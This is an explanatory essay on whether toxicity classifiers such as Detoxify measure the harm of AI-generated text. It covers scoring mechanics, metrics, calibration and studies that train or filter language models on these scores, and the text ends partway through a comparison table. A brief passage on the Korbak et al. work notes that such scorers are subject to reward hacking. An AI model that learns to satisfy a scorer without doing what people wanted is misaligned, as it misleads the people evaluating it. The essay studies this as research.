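# Toxicity classifiers such as Detoxify as measures of how harmful generated text is

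## What Detoxify is and how it turns text into a score

A toxicity classifier is a program that takes a piece of text and returns a toxicity score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely people are to label the text toxic. Detoxify is a free, open-source set of these classifiers. Unitary, a content-moderation software company, released it in November 2020 to help researchers and moderators find abusive comments. It is still widely used. Ecosyste.ms' *detoxify*, a page in an index of open-source software, lists 108,395 downloads in one month, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers one of the models as a built-in toxicity detector in its tool for evaluating language models.

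Researchers also use Detoxify outside comment moderation, to rank text generated by language models by how harmful it is. Suppose a model has produced ten thousand harmful documents, including insults, threats, scam letters and instructions for making poisons. A researcher wants to order them from mild to severe, perhaps to train one model on the mild end and another on the severe end and compare the two. Reading them all would take weeks, but Detoxify can score them in minutes on one graphics card. Sorting by score may not put the documents in order of severity, however. That depends on what the score estimates, which in turn depends on who labelled the comments used to train Detoxify and what question they answered.

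### The comments and their raters

The labels come from Jigsaw, a Google unit whose work includes countering online abuse. In 2017 Jigsaw launched Perspective API, a free online toxicity scorer that Google will close on 31 December 2026. Unlike Detoxify, Perspective is closed, so a website sends a comment to Google's servers and gets scores back but doesn't get a copy of the model. According to Jigsaw, publishers and platforms worldwide use it as part of their moderation.

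Two complaints followed the launch, as Unitary's Laura Hanu, James Thewlis and Sasha Haco recount in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*. A single general score did not suit sites with different rules, since one site might want to catch threats and leave profanity alone while another wanted the reverse. And the model gave high scores to harmless sentences that mentioned gender, sexual orientation, religion or disability. The team behind Perspective responded by inviting outside developers to do better, in three yearly competitions on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine-learning contests:

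- The Toxic Comment Classification Challenge (2018) used comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors argue about articles. Entrants had to predict six labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists 159,571 comments for training and 63,978 for testing.
- The Unintended Bias challenge (2019) used comments from Civil Comments, a commenting service for news sites. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* gives 1,804,874 training comments, some of which also carry labels for the identities they mention. Entrants had to recognise toxicity without treating those mentions as a sign of it.
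- The Multilingual challenge (2020) combined the two English collections for training and tested entrants on comments in Turkish, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian and French.

Up to ten crowd workers rated a typical comment. Some comments went to far more people, in a few cases thousands, partly because Jigsaw used them to check the raters' accuracy. Unitary's *Detoxify* (2024), the library's guide, lists the four answers raters could choose. "Toxic" meant "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that was somewhat likely to make the reader leave a discussion or give up on sharing their view. "Very Toxic" meant "a very hateful, aggressive, or disrespectful comment" that was very likely to have the same effect. The others were "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic".

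Toxicity, in the Jigsaw datasets, is roughly rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Raters were not asked about harm, meaning damage to people that a text causes or helps to cause. A rater who chose "Very Toxic" over "Toxic" was judging severity, but only in the sense of how hostile a comment would feel to someone taking part in the conversation. Polite instructions for poisoning a reservoir, for example, probably wouldn't make anyone leave a talk page, despite the harm they could help to cause.

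### The three models

Hanu and colleagues at Unitary found that none of the Kaggle entrants had published their trained models, so they trained their own on the same data, borrowing from the best entries. They released one model for each of the three competitions. Each started from a language model that a large company had trained on huge amounts of unlabelled text, and Unitary continued the training on Jigsaw's labelled comments.

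*Original* starts from BERT, which Google introduced in 2018, and predicts the six labels of the first challenge. *Unbiased* starts from RoBERTa, which Facebook made in 2019 by training BERT's design for much longer and with larger batches. It predicts seven toxicity labels (the first six under slightly different names, plus "sexual explicit") and nine labels for mentions of identities such as "female", "muslim" or "black". *Multilingual* starts from XLM-RoBERTa, a related model that Facebook trained on 100 languages, and predicts the same toxicity labels as *unbiased*. Unitary advises using it only for the seven languages in its comment data.

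The model names can be slightly misleading. "Unbiased" refers to the aim of the second challenge, and Detoxify's makers expect all three models to show some bias. Unitary retrained the *unbiased* model in September 2021 on the Wikipedia comments as well as those from Civil Comments, so the current version differs from the one released at launch. On the model card for *unbiased toxic roberta*, Unitary also warns that the copies on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, give different results from the Detoxify library. Readers therefore can't tell which of several scorers a paper used if it reports only "we used Detoxify".

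### From text to number

Detoxify first uses a tokenizer to split the text into tokens. Each token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one, and has an entry in a fixed vocabulary. According to the settings files hosted on Hugging Face, the vocabulary has 30,522 entries for *original* and 50,265 for *unbiased*.

The network turns each token into a list of 768 numbers and then revises those lists in 12 successive layers. Each layer mixes in information from the other tokens, so the list for "kill" can come out differently in "kill the process" and "kill the neighbours". A special token at the start of the text collects information from the whole, and after the last layer its list, lightly processed, serves as a summary of the text. Call that summary *h*. For every label *k* the model holds a list of weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, and it computes one number, the logit:

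$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

A logit can take any value, positive or negative. The last step squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function:

$$s_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_k}}$$

A comment with a toxicity logit of 0.85 gets a score of $1/(1 + e^{-0.85})$, or about 0.70. A logit of 0 gives 0.5. Each label goes through its own sigmoid, so the scores for one text need not add up to 1, and a comment can get 0.98 for toxicity and 0.95 for insult. *Original* produces six scores and *unbiased* produces sixteen, as its settings on Hugging Face show. A researcher who wants one number per document has to pick a label, usually plain toxicity.

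The sigmoid flattens differences between logits at both ends of its range. Logits of 6, 8 and 10, for example, become 0.9975, 0.9997 and 0.99995. The function always rises, so the order is preserved, but all three scores round to 1.00 at two decimals. This hardly matters for comment moderation, but it matters a good deal when sorting documents that all score high. Keeping full precision or sorting by the logits solves the problem.

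In Unitary's launch post, *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, the sentence "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.70%, and the same sentence without "stupid" scores 0.05%. Inverting the sigmoid gives logits of about 5.8 and −7.6, so one mild adjective moved the logit by more than 13 points.

Detoxify's models also limit how much text they can score at once. BERT has 512 positions for tokens, or roughly 350 to 400 English words. RoBERTa's settings list 514, but two of those are unused, so the limit is the same. This is ample for comments but short for generated stories, essays or transcripts. In the thread *Any suggestions to handle longer text?* on Detoxify's GitHub page, one user reported that longer texts made the program fail with an error. Cutting off the excess avoids the error, but then the score covers only the opening.

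The user proposed splitting the text and averaging the scores of the parts. Another commenter suggested taking the maximum, because the model works as a detector and one objectionable passage should count against the whole text. The choice can reverse a ranking. If document A has four parts that score 0.95, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, and document B has four parts that each score 0.60, A is worse by the maximum (0.95 against 0.60) but B is worse by the average (0.60 against 0.25). The maximum also tends to rank long documents higher because they have more parts that could score high. A study that ranks long documents should therefore state how it handled length, since readers cannot work this out from the scores.

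### What the network learned to predict

Training adjusts the network's weights to bring its scores closer to targets derived from the raters' votes. There are two ways to turn votes into a target, and Jigsaw's data contain both kinds of target.

According to TensorFlow, each label in the Wikipedia data is 1 if a majority of annotators assigned the attribute to the comment and 0 otherwise, so a comment that six of ten raters called toxic gets the same label as one that all ten did. The Civil Comments data keep a fraction between 0 and 1 for each comment, though the competition converted these to yes/no labels for its test sets, using a cutoff of 0.5. Unitary's guide and launch post do not specify whether the company trained *unbiased* on the fractions or on yes/no versions of them.

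This affects what a score means. The standard penalty for a classifier of this kind is cross-entropy, which for a target *t* and a score *s* is

$$L = -\left[\,t \log s + (1-t)\log(1-s)\,\right]$$

For comments that the network cannot tell apart, the average penalty is lowest when *s* equals the average of their targets. Training therefore moves the score towards the share of raters who would object if the targets are fractions, and towards the chance that a majority would object if the targets are yes/no. If six in ten raters reliably object to a certain kind of comment, a model trained on fractions should score it at about 0.6, and a model trained on majorities should score it close to 1.

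(Unitary's recipe for *unbiased* was somewhat more elaborate. The company combined a loss for toxicity with a loss for identity mentions, and gave the toxicity labels extra weight on comments that had identity labels.)

Under either version, the target records agreement among raters. Severity, meaning how bad the harm is, affects it only to the extent that worse comments attract more votes. This may often be the case, since a slur draws more objections than a sarcastic aside. But half the raters may miss a veiled threat, even though all of them will recognise a less harmful crude insult. The separate "severe toxicity" output has the same limitation, because it estimates the chance of a stronger label rather than how bad the harm is.

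### What a high AUC is evidence of

Unitary measures the quality of its models by AUC ("area under the curve") and reports high figures. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. On the percentage scale that Unitary uses, random scoring gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100.

| Model | What the figure is | Detoxify | Best Kaggle entry |
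|---|---|---|---|
| *original* | mean AUC over six labels | 98.64 | 98.86 |
| *unbiased* | blend of overall and identity-group AUCs | 93.74 | 94.73 |
| *multilingual* | AUC for the toxicity label | 92.11 | 95.36 |

The small gaps in the first two rows are respectable, because the winning entries averaged the outputs of several models, while each Detoxify figure comes from a single model. Smaller versions of the first two models score less than half a point lower. The *multilingual* model's score ranges from 89.18 for Italian to 97.19 for Turkish.

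The five-point difference between *original* and *unbiased* doesn't show that *unbiased* is worse, because the two scores come from different tests and formulas. For the second challenge, the organisers computed three extra AUCs for each identity group: one on comments that mention the group, one comparing harmless comments that mention it with toxic comments that don't, and one comparing toxic comments that mention it with harmless comments that don't. They then averaged these across groups and combined the result with the overall AUC. This lowers the score of a model that does well overall but rates comments as more toxic whenever they mention a religion.

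Kaggle's AUC score is calculated only from pairs of one toxic and one non-toxic comment. It therefore doesn't measure whether a classifier ranks toxic comments by severity, which is a problem for someone comparing ten thousand harmful documents. If four toxic comments, ranging from a death threat to a mild jibe, score 0.99, 0.97, 0.93 and 0.90, and all the non-toxic ones score below 0.5, the AUC is 100. If the four scores were reversed, so that the death threat got 0.90 and the jibe got 0.99, the AUC would still be 100, as it would for all 24 ways of assigning them.

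The published figures are no evidence of whether Detoxify ranks harmful texts well or badly, because the metric leaves out the comparisons the researcher needs. Jigsaw seems to have regarded ranking as a task in its own right, since it later ran a separate competition on rating the severity of toxic comments. It scored entries by their average agreement with annotators and pointed entrants to Unitary's model as one possible starting point.

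### Rankings, bands, thresholds and calibration

Toxicity scores can be used in several ways, with different requirements for the score. Ranking requires the least, since it sorts documents by score and uses only their order. A percentile band is a slice of a ranking, such as the top tenth or the middle fifth. To compare mild with severe material, researchers often divide a collection into bands and treat or train on each one separately. This kind of experiment is called a subset comparison here. A threshold is a fixed score above which a text counts as toxic.

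A document's toxicity band depends on the other documents in its collection. A text that scores 0.80 might fall in the top band of a polite collection and the bottom band of an abusive one, so the "top 10% by toxicity" in one study may not resemble the "top 10%" in another. Thresholds avoid this problem, but they rely on a given score having a stable meaning.

Calibration is the agreement between a score and an observed frequency. If a scorer is calibrated, about 70 in 100 of the texts it scores at 0.7 carry the label. A scorer can rank texts well without being calibrated. For example, squaring every score turns 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 into 0.81, 0.49 and 0.04. The order, the bands and the AUC stay the same, but a threshold of 0.5 now catches one of the three texts instead of two, and at most one of the two sets of scores can be calibrated.

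It is unclear how well Detoxify's scores are calibrated, and the published guidance is inconsistent. In a GitHub thread, a user asked whether the scores are probabilities, like Perspective's, or measure how toxic the text is. The user quoted Perspective's documentation, in which a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" would indicate that 8 out of 10 people would see the comment as toxic. The reply said that Detoxify's scores are probabilities of a similar kind, and that 0.7 "sounds like a good starting point for a threshold". But Unitary's *How to select thresholds*, which covers the company's commercial product, describes a score as representing how present a characteristic is in the content, and calls the scores uncalibrated. A 0.5 might correspond to 20% confidence for one category and 70% for another. The product's default threshold is 0.9 for "toxic" and 0.6 for "obscene", and Unitary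 recommends that customers set their own using labelled samples of their data.

The commercial scores may not behave exactly like the free library's, but a text scoring 0.8 counts as toxic under the thread's advice and acceptable under the product's default. This is a reason to distrust claims like "12% of outputs were toxic" that don't state the threshold.

Perspective explicitly presents its scores as probabilities, but they haven't matched outside raters' judgments well either. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, only 50% of participants agreed with the label on content that Perspective had rated 90% likely to be toxic. Some of that gap probably reflects a different group of raters with different standards, rather than a calculation error. But this still makes the scores hard to interpret, because the share of people who would call a text toxic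 depends on who is asked.

Poor calibration is the smaller problem for the researcher with the ten thousand documents, because they can still be sorted by score. But if the score tracks something other than harm, the order will be wrong, and recalibrating the toxicity label won't fix it.

### The limits Unitary documents

Unitary's most repeated warning is that its models will probably rate a comment as toxic if it contains swearing, insults or profanity, whatever the author's tone or intent, even if the author is joking or being self-deprecating. The company uses the essay sentence to illustrate this. Comments without rude words can also score highly. In the same post, Unitary reports a score of 91.41% for "Women are not as smart as men". The network has evidently learned to detect some demeaning claims, at least in forms that were common in its training comments.

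Unitary's second warning is that the models will probably behave unpredictably on text that differs from Wikipedia and Civil Comments. It tested them mostly on the competitions' own test sets. In Scientific American, the makers say the models are likely to fail on unfamiliar examples of toxic language, and that developers should train them further on data from their own setting. A language model's output is quite different from what the raters saw. It can be long, grammatical and calm, and it often takes the form of a story or a set of instructions rather than a comment on a news article.

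Unitary also says that the definition of toxicity is subjective, and asks users to treat the library as a way to identify the *potential* for toxicity. It intends the library for research, further training on carefully built datasets, and helping moderators flag harmful content faster. Moderators review whatever the model flags, so a wrong score wastes a few seconds of their time, but no one catches the mistake when the score alone decides which half of an experiment a document goes into. AWS similarly warns that the scores from its evaluation tool "may be biased or unreliable" and says it provides the detectors for convenience only.

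### Scoring a model instead of a document

Researchers also use toxicity scores to grade the language models that produce the text. The best-known method comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), in which Samuel Gehman and colleagues collected about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages. They had each model continue every opening 25 times and scored the continuations with Perspective. Two summary numbers from that work have become standard, and researchers now compute them with Detoxify too.

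Expected maximum toxicity takes the highest score among the 25 continuations of each opening and averages those maxima over all *N* openings:

$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{1 \le j \le 25} s_{ij}$$

Toxicity probability is the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. If the highest scores for two openings are 0.9 and 0.3, the expected maximum toxicity is 0.6 and the toxicity probability is 0.5.

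Both numbers describe a model's worst behaviour over repeated tries, and they are much higher than the rate for a single output. If each continuation independently had a 3% chance of reaching 0.5, the chance that at least one of 25 would reach it is $1 - 0.97^{25}$, or about 53%. Reading that toxicity probability of 0.53 as the share of the model's outputs that are toxic would overstate the share by a factor of almost twenty. Both numbers also depend on how many continuations are sampled, so results from 25 tries and from 10 are not comparable.

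Toxicity probability uses a threshold, so a worst continuation at 0.51 counts the same as one at 0.99. Expected maximum toxicity averages the raw scores of the worst continuations, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the average as much as a rise from 0.9 to 1.0. Because the scores come from a sigmoid, the second rise can reflect a far larger change in the underlying logit.

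## The case for ranking text by toxicity score

Most people who rank text with Detoxify know that it makes mistakes, but they argue that an experiment on large groups of documents doesn't need a scorer that is right about every one. If documents with higher scores are more harmful on average, a free program that can score millions of them may be more useful than a careful judge who can read a few hundred.

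### Cheap, repeatable and right on average

The most obvious advantage of a classifier is that it spares people from reading the text themselves. The best-known experiment of this kind, described below, used 3.32 billion tokens of training text, or roughly 2.5 billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 80 working years to read it all, and some of it would be very unpleasant.

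Machine scoring requires running a network over the text, which by a common rule of thumb takes about a third as much compute as training a network of the same size on it. In that experiment, the scorer and the trained model were about the same size, so scoring may have added about a third to the compute for one training run. The compute for scoring doesn't depend on the trained model's size, so for a model 100 times larger, trained on the same text, the same scores would add about a third of one percent.

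Detoxify's scores are also repeatable. Each version has fixed weights, so it will give the same text the same score next year, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. Hosted language models are less consistent. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, label about 60,000 news comments twice, and 2.4% of the labels changed between the two runs.

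The argument from averages takes a little algebra. Suppose that a share $p_A$ of the texts in group A are toxic by human standards, and a share $p_B$ in group B. The classifier flags a fraction TPR (the true-positive rate) of the toxic texts and a fraction FPR (the false-positive rate) of the others. The share it flags in a group is then $\text{TPR}\,p + \text{FPR}\,(1-p)$, and the difference between the groups is

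$$f_A - f_B = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})(p_A - p_B)$$

The classifier's mistakes shrink the gap between the groups, but they can't reverse it as long as the classifier flags toxic texts more often than harmless ones. Yue proves a more general version that also covers trends.

The same work compared classifiers with crowd labels on 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments. One Detoxify model, which had not trained on these labels, caught 54.2% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the rest, at a threshold where it flagged as many comments as the crowd did. It performed poorly on individual comments, missing nearly half of the toxic ones, but its TPR minus FPR was still 0.504. If 30% of group A and 10% of group B were toxic, this model would flag about 18.9% and 8.8%, so the measured gap would be about 10 points instead of 20 but in the right direction.

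With 1,000 documents in each group, that 10-point gap is more than six times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With only 20 in each group, the gap would be smaller than one standard error and would provide almost no evidence of a real difference.

Users of Detoxify can also point out that human ratings are noisy. Yue measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The Detoxify model scored 0.50 against the crowd's majority, while a single crowd rater scored 0.43 against the majority of the other raters. Detoxify's *unbiased* model scored 0.71, but it had trained partly on these labels. When Claude Haiku and the larger Claude Sonnet rated a sample of the comments from 0 to 100, they scored 0.31 and 0.33, again flagging as many comments as the crowd did.

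Detoxify also did well on a group trend. In the crowd's labels, toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of depth in a reply thread. Detoxify showed almost no change, at +0.01 points per level. Claude Haiku, using its own judgment of what to call toxic, showed a rise of 0.93 points per level, because it tended to flag comments containing the word "you", which is more common in deeper replies. A newer, more capable model is therefore not necessarily better for comparing groups.

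Haiku's failure also shows that the formula assumes the classifier has the same true and false positive rates in both groups. If the false positive rate is higher in one group, a larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Subsets chosen by score may not meet this assumption, which is a separate and serious problem.

### Training on the scores

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) is a prime example of this approach. A language model learns by imitating its training text, including the abusive parts, and developers usually try to correct the result afterwards. The paper examines whether a scorer can steer the model away from such text from the start.

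The study trained models with 124 million parameters (adjustable weights) on 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. It used Detoxify's *unbiased* model to score the text. Because Detoxify had learned from short texts, mostly comments, the study split every document into sentences and scored each one separately. This also avoids the 512-token limit, but it means each sentence is scored without its context.

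They tried five ways of using the scores, of which two worked best overall:

- Filtering averages the sentence scores in each document and discards the documents above a cutoff. The model then goes through the remaining documents several times, so that it trains on as many tokens as it otherwise would.
- Conditional training keeps every document but puts a marker in front of nearly every sentence, meaning "good" if its toxicity score is low and "bad" if it is not. When the researchers later generated text, they started the model off with the "good" marker. The model could therefore learn from unpleasant text without being likely to reproduce it.

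The cutoffs were surprisingly low. Korbak and colleagues list 0.00056 for conditional training, which implies that a sentence could get the "bad" marker even if Detoxify put its chance of being toxic below 0.1%. Unitary's harmless sentence about being tired of writing an essay scored 0.0005, so it would only just have counted as good. The filtering cutoff was 0.00078. A document with one sentence at 0.95 would need more than 1,200 sentences to keep its average below that, even if all the others scored zero. Nobody would call a text toxic at 0.001, so the cutoffs make sense only as positions in a ranking, which is how defenders of these scores want people to use them.

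The researchers generated 4,096 texts from each model, between 10 and 128 tokens long, and averaged their Detoxify scores. The average was 0.0141 with standard training and 0.0011 with conditional training, a reduction of about 92%. The scores added up to about 58 and 4.5 respectively, which would be the expected numbers of toxic texts if the scores were calibrated.

This difference is far too large to be explained by chance in which texts were sampled. Scores between 0 and 1 with an average of *m* have a variance of at most $m(1-m)$, so we can bound the sampling error without seeing the individual scores. Even with the maximum variance, the two averages are 6.8 standard errors apart.

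Other results point the same way:

- The average score for conditional training kept falling throughout the run, with no clear plateau, and the highest-scoring outputs improved as well.
- Conditional training cost little in ability. The model slightly beat the standard one at predicting the last word of a passage, and nearly matched it on a set of language-understanding tasks.
- The researchers had another language model spend ten rounds writing prompts meant to draw out offensive text. The most effective prompts against the standard model produced replies with an average score of 0.96. Against the conditionally trained model the figure was 0.16, although its scores were still rising after ten rounds.
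- Models that got the markers only in the last half or last tenth of training ended up with worse scores than the model that had them throughout.

Korbak and colleagues call the average Detoxify score a "misalignment score". They use the same name in their two other tasks for counts of pieces of personal information and of violations of a Python style guide. So the term means only how far the output falls short of what the chosen scorer rewards. A 92% fall in "misalignment" here is a fall in the toxicity score, though a reader might take it to mean that the model's goals or honesty had changed. The same classifier also both guided the training and graded the result.

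*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, a forum post that shares its title with the paper, acknowledges this kind of weakness. It describes such classifiers as "limited and subject to reward hacking", meaning that a model can learn to score well without doing what people wanted. The researchers replied that the method would also work with better scorers. That seems right, and it means their argument doesn't depend on Detoxify specifically. The experiment is good evidence that an easily computed score can steer a model, but it wasn't designed to show that this score measures harm.

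### What researchers have done with it since

Researchers have since reused the testing procedure from that small-model experiment. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each training document's web domain, such as "en.wikipedia.org", before its text so that the model could learn what kind of text came from where. To see whether these labels could also reduce harmful output, they followed the earlier protocol, generating 4,096 samples of the same length with the same sampling settings and scoring them with Detoxify's *unbiased* model. Starting generation with Wikipedia's address made the average toxicity score several times lower than that of a standard model without the address.

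This use of Detoxify is in one respect cleaner than the original. Gao and colleagues did not select or mark their training data by toxicity score, so the model could not directly learn the scorer's quirks. Text in the style of an encyclopedia unsurprisingly scores low, and comparing averages is enough to show it.

Others use Detoxify to choose examples. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, wanted to find the parts of the training data that make a model toxic. They needed toxic texts to trace back to that data, and used Detoxify to select them from RealToxicityPrompts, explicitly to avoid the cost of human labelling. They then penalised the model for predicting the training tokens identified by the tracing, and report up to a tenfold reduction in toxicity. They also used Detoxify to score the results, on up to 10,000 prompts per benchmark with 25 completions each. That can mean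 250,000 short texts for one model on one benchmark, which would take a person almost 700 hours at ten seconds per text.

Much of the recent work compares methods for making models less toxic. *UniDetox* (2025) used Detoxify to rank several of these methods on three models with about seven billion parameters, by expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) suppressed features inside a model that seemed to respond to vulgar language, and measured the effect by the average Detoxify score on 1,199 difficult prompts. In GPT-2, the strongest settings brought the score close to zero but made almost all the output incoherent. Incoherent text is rarely offensive, so a low average score shows an improvement only if the text still makes sense. Goyal and colleagues, like most of the other groups, checked coherence separately.

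Developers also use toxicity scores to clean training data. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual language model, reports removing the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language. The developers trained their own classifiers instead of using Detoxify, but the reasoning is the same. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, is more cautious. It accepts a text if Detoxify's highest score across its categories is below 0.1 and rejects it if that score is above 0.5. Texts in between can go to a language model, which is more expensive to run, for a second assessment. However, a calmly worded dangerous text may score below 0.1 and be accepted without that assessment.

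### Do people agree with the order?

A toxicity ranking is of little use if people disagree with it. The most relevant check comes from *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which steers a language model with two helper models, one trained on toxic comments and one on non-toxic comments. At each step, the method raises the probability of words that are more likely under the non-toxic helper and lowers the probability of words that are more likely under the toxic one. By Perspective's scores, 52.0% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries with GPT-2 alone, compared with 12.8% with the method. Three rival methods fell in between.

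Liu and colleagues also asked people to judge the text, because they knew such classifiers were "far from ideal". They picked 120 prompts at random and compared their method with plain GPT-2 and each of the three rivals, using two pairs of continuations per prompt for each comparison, or 960 pairs in total. Three crowd workers judged each pair, choosing the less toxic continuation. They rated the new method less toxic more often than every alternative, so the human judgments and the automatic scores both favored it in all four comparisons.

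The margin over plain GPT-2 was only 10%, while toxicity probability fell fourfold, but the automatic figure counts the worst of 25 continuations and the raters saw one at a time. In a later replication, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) reproduced the drop in Perspective scores. They also found that about 4.2% of single continuations from a small GPT-2 model scored above 0.5 when the prompt was harmless. The raters therefore probably found little to object to in either continuation in most pairs, and a modest margin is about what one should expect.

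This is good evidence for the defence's claim, which is about groups. It is weaker evidence for Detoxify in particular, since the scorer was Perspective. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.85 between Perspective and Detoxify scores on tweets. However, both classifiers were trained on comments labelled by people for Jigsaw, so they may well share some mistakes.

Evidence about individual texts is more mixed. In Jigsaw's competition on severity, raters saw two comments and chose the more harmful one, using their own notion of toxicity. In *Which one is more toxic?*, Das, Saha and Das (2022) trained several models on the same Wikipedia comments used to train Detoxify's *original* model. The better ones agreed with the raters on 79% to 80% of the test pairs, and the competition's winning entry reached 81.39%. Random guessing would give 50%. Das and colleagues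 also reviewed the 100 pairs where their best model disagreed most strongly with the raters. They sided with the model in 68 cases and with the raters in 3, and called the other 29 ties. This count may be biased because they were checking their own model.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the 80% figure. Das and colleagues weighted the labels by hand to get a scale of severity, from 4 for "toxic" to 12 for "severe toxic". Someone who sorts by Detoxify's plain toxicity score doesn't have the benefit of those weights. The same models agreed with only about 61% of the judgments in the validation set, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. A much simpler program that just gives weights to fragments of words reached 78.57% on the test pairs, so most of the agreement seems to come from recognising bad words.

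*OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) shows most clearly that toxicity scores can distinguish groups of texts without being enough to judge individual ones. The project compared Detoxify's scores with human labels on 115,153 messages that volunteers had written and labelled for training chat assistants. The scores correlated with the labels, and messages that moderators had deleted scored higher on average than those they had kept. The project still concluded that the scores alone could not determine which messages to exclude. A defender of toxicity scores can accept that limit and still use the scores to compare groups of texts.

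### When the defence holds

The evidence supports ranking by toxicity score under fairly specific conditions. The texts should be short and informal, like the comments Detoxify was trained on, and the harmful ones should be harmful because of hostile language. The groups being compared should contain hundreds or thousands of texts. The difference in score should be wide, because the scores agree less with human judgments among texts that score alike. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) found that this agreement dropped sharply among high-scoring outputs of detoxified models.

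The researcher with ten thousand harmful documents meets some of these conditions. Each tenth of the collection has 1,000 documents, which is plenty. Comparing the top tenth with the bottom tenth is much safer than comparing neighbouring tenths, whose scores may differ only in the third decimal place. The main difficulty is the kind of text. The defence mostly applies to a collection of insults and threats, but if the collection also contains scam letters and instructions for making poisons, neither the algebra nor the human comparisons above give much reason to trust the ranking.

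A researcher could test whether high-scoring documents are more harmful by drawing 240 random pairs, each with one document from the top band of scores and one from the bottom, hiding the scores, and asking people which document could do more damage. If the two bands were equally harmful, people would pick the high-scoring document about half the time, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A result of 60% would be fairly strong evidence that the top band is more harmful. The reading would take a few days at most.

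## The case that toxicity scores measure rudeness rather than harm

Critics argue that toxicity scores measure rudeness rather than harm. Averaging scores over thousands of documents wouldn't fix this, because averaging only cancels out random mistakes. Their complaint concerns construct validity, the degree to which an instrument measures the concept its users say it measures. A bathroom scale, for example, gives repeatable readings that are somewhat related to fitness, but it would be a poor way to pick a running team.

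*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) gives the most detailed version of the argument. It identifies 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 18 are critiques, 83 mainly evaluate Perspective as a baseline for detecting abusive language, and 140 use it as a measuring instrument. Within that last group, 50 papers use it to study online discussion, 29 to filter training data and 61 to evaluate language models. Any gap between toxicity and what the researchers cared about could carry over into the findings of those 140 papers.

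### Concept, definition and instrument

To build a measure, social scientists usually start with a concept, often a broad and disputed one such as harm. They turn it into a construct, an explicit definition of what counts, and then design an instrument that assigns numbers. Hartmann and colleagues find problems with both Perspective's definition and its instrument.

Under Jigsaw's definition, a toxic comment is likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that this often doesn't happen. Toxic conversations on Twitter, for instance, tend to produce larger and deeper reply trees than others. A comment's effect also depends on who reads it, since the same text can repel one person and draw in another. Perspective also gives separate scores for threats, insults, profanity and other attributes, but Jigsaw defines each in a single sentence and doesn't explain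 how they relate to overall toxicity.

The labels don't quite match the public definition, which says a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions for raters allowed the label if *either* condition held. Under that looser rule, raters could label all three of these comments toxic: a friendly insult between two regulars, a calm remark that people of the reader's religion don't belong on the site, and an abusive tirade. Only the tirade clearly meets both conditions. Unitary's guide also joins the two conditions, so a Detoxify user who reads it wouldn't notice the difference. The looser rule probably gives more weight to rudeness, because raters can see a rude word but have to guess whether a stranger would leave.

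A toxicity classifier scores text without information about who wrote it, who it is aimed at or what came before. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a researcher who mentions launching some faulty experiments and adds, "They should all be killed." The remark is harmless when read with the previous sentence, but looks like a call for murder on its own. Korbak and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence scoring would create this problem.

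Finally, Hartmann and colleagues argue that the score corresponds to neither the prevalence of toxic text nor its severity. The point about severity is the familiar one that a likely label isn't the same as a serious harm. The point about prevalence is specific to Perspective. Jigsaw normalised its scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, which is unlike almost any real forum. Suppose that 80% of the comments scoring 0.8 in that dataset are toxic, and that only 5% of all comments on a real forum are. If the toxic and non-toxic comments are otherwise similar in the two places, the share of toxic comments among those scoring 0.8 on the forum is

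$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.95} \approx 0.17$$

About 17 in 100 would be toxic, rather than 80.

High accuracy on a benchmark isn't evidence against these objections. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the labels in toxicity benchmarks usually come from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training labels. A classifier can therefore score well by learning that scheme, whether or not the scheme captures anything important. Likewise, even a κ of 1 between Detoxify and the crowd in Yue's comparison would show only that Detoxify reproduces the crowd's labels.

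### What Detoxify inherits

Detoxify shares the problems that come from Jigsaw's data, but avoids most of those that come from running a closed service.

| Problem with Perspective | Does Detoxify share it? |
|---|---|
| Definition tied to leaving a discussion | Yes, through the labels |
| Looser rule for raters | Yes, through the labels |
| No context | Yes, it receives only the text |
| Little information about the raters | Largely, because public weights don't reveal who they were |
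| Scores normalised to a half-toxic dataset | No, but the scores still reflect the mix of comments in its training data |
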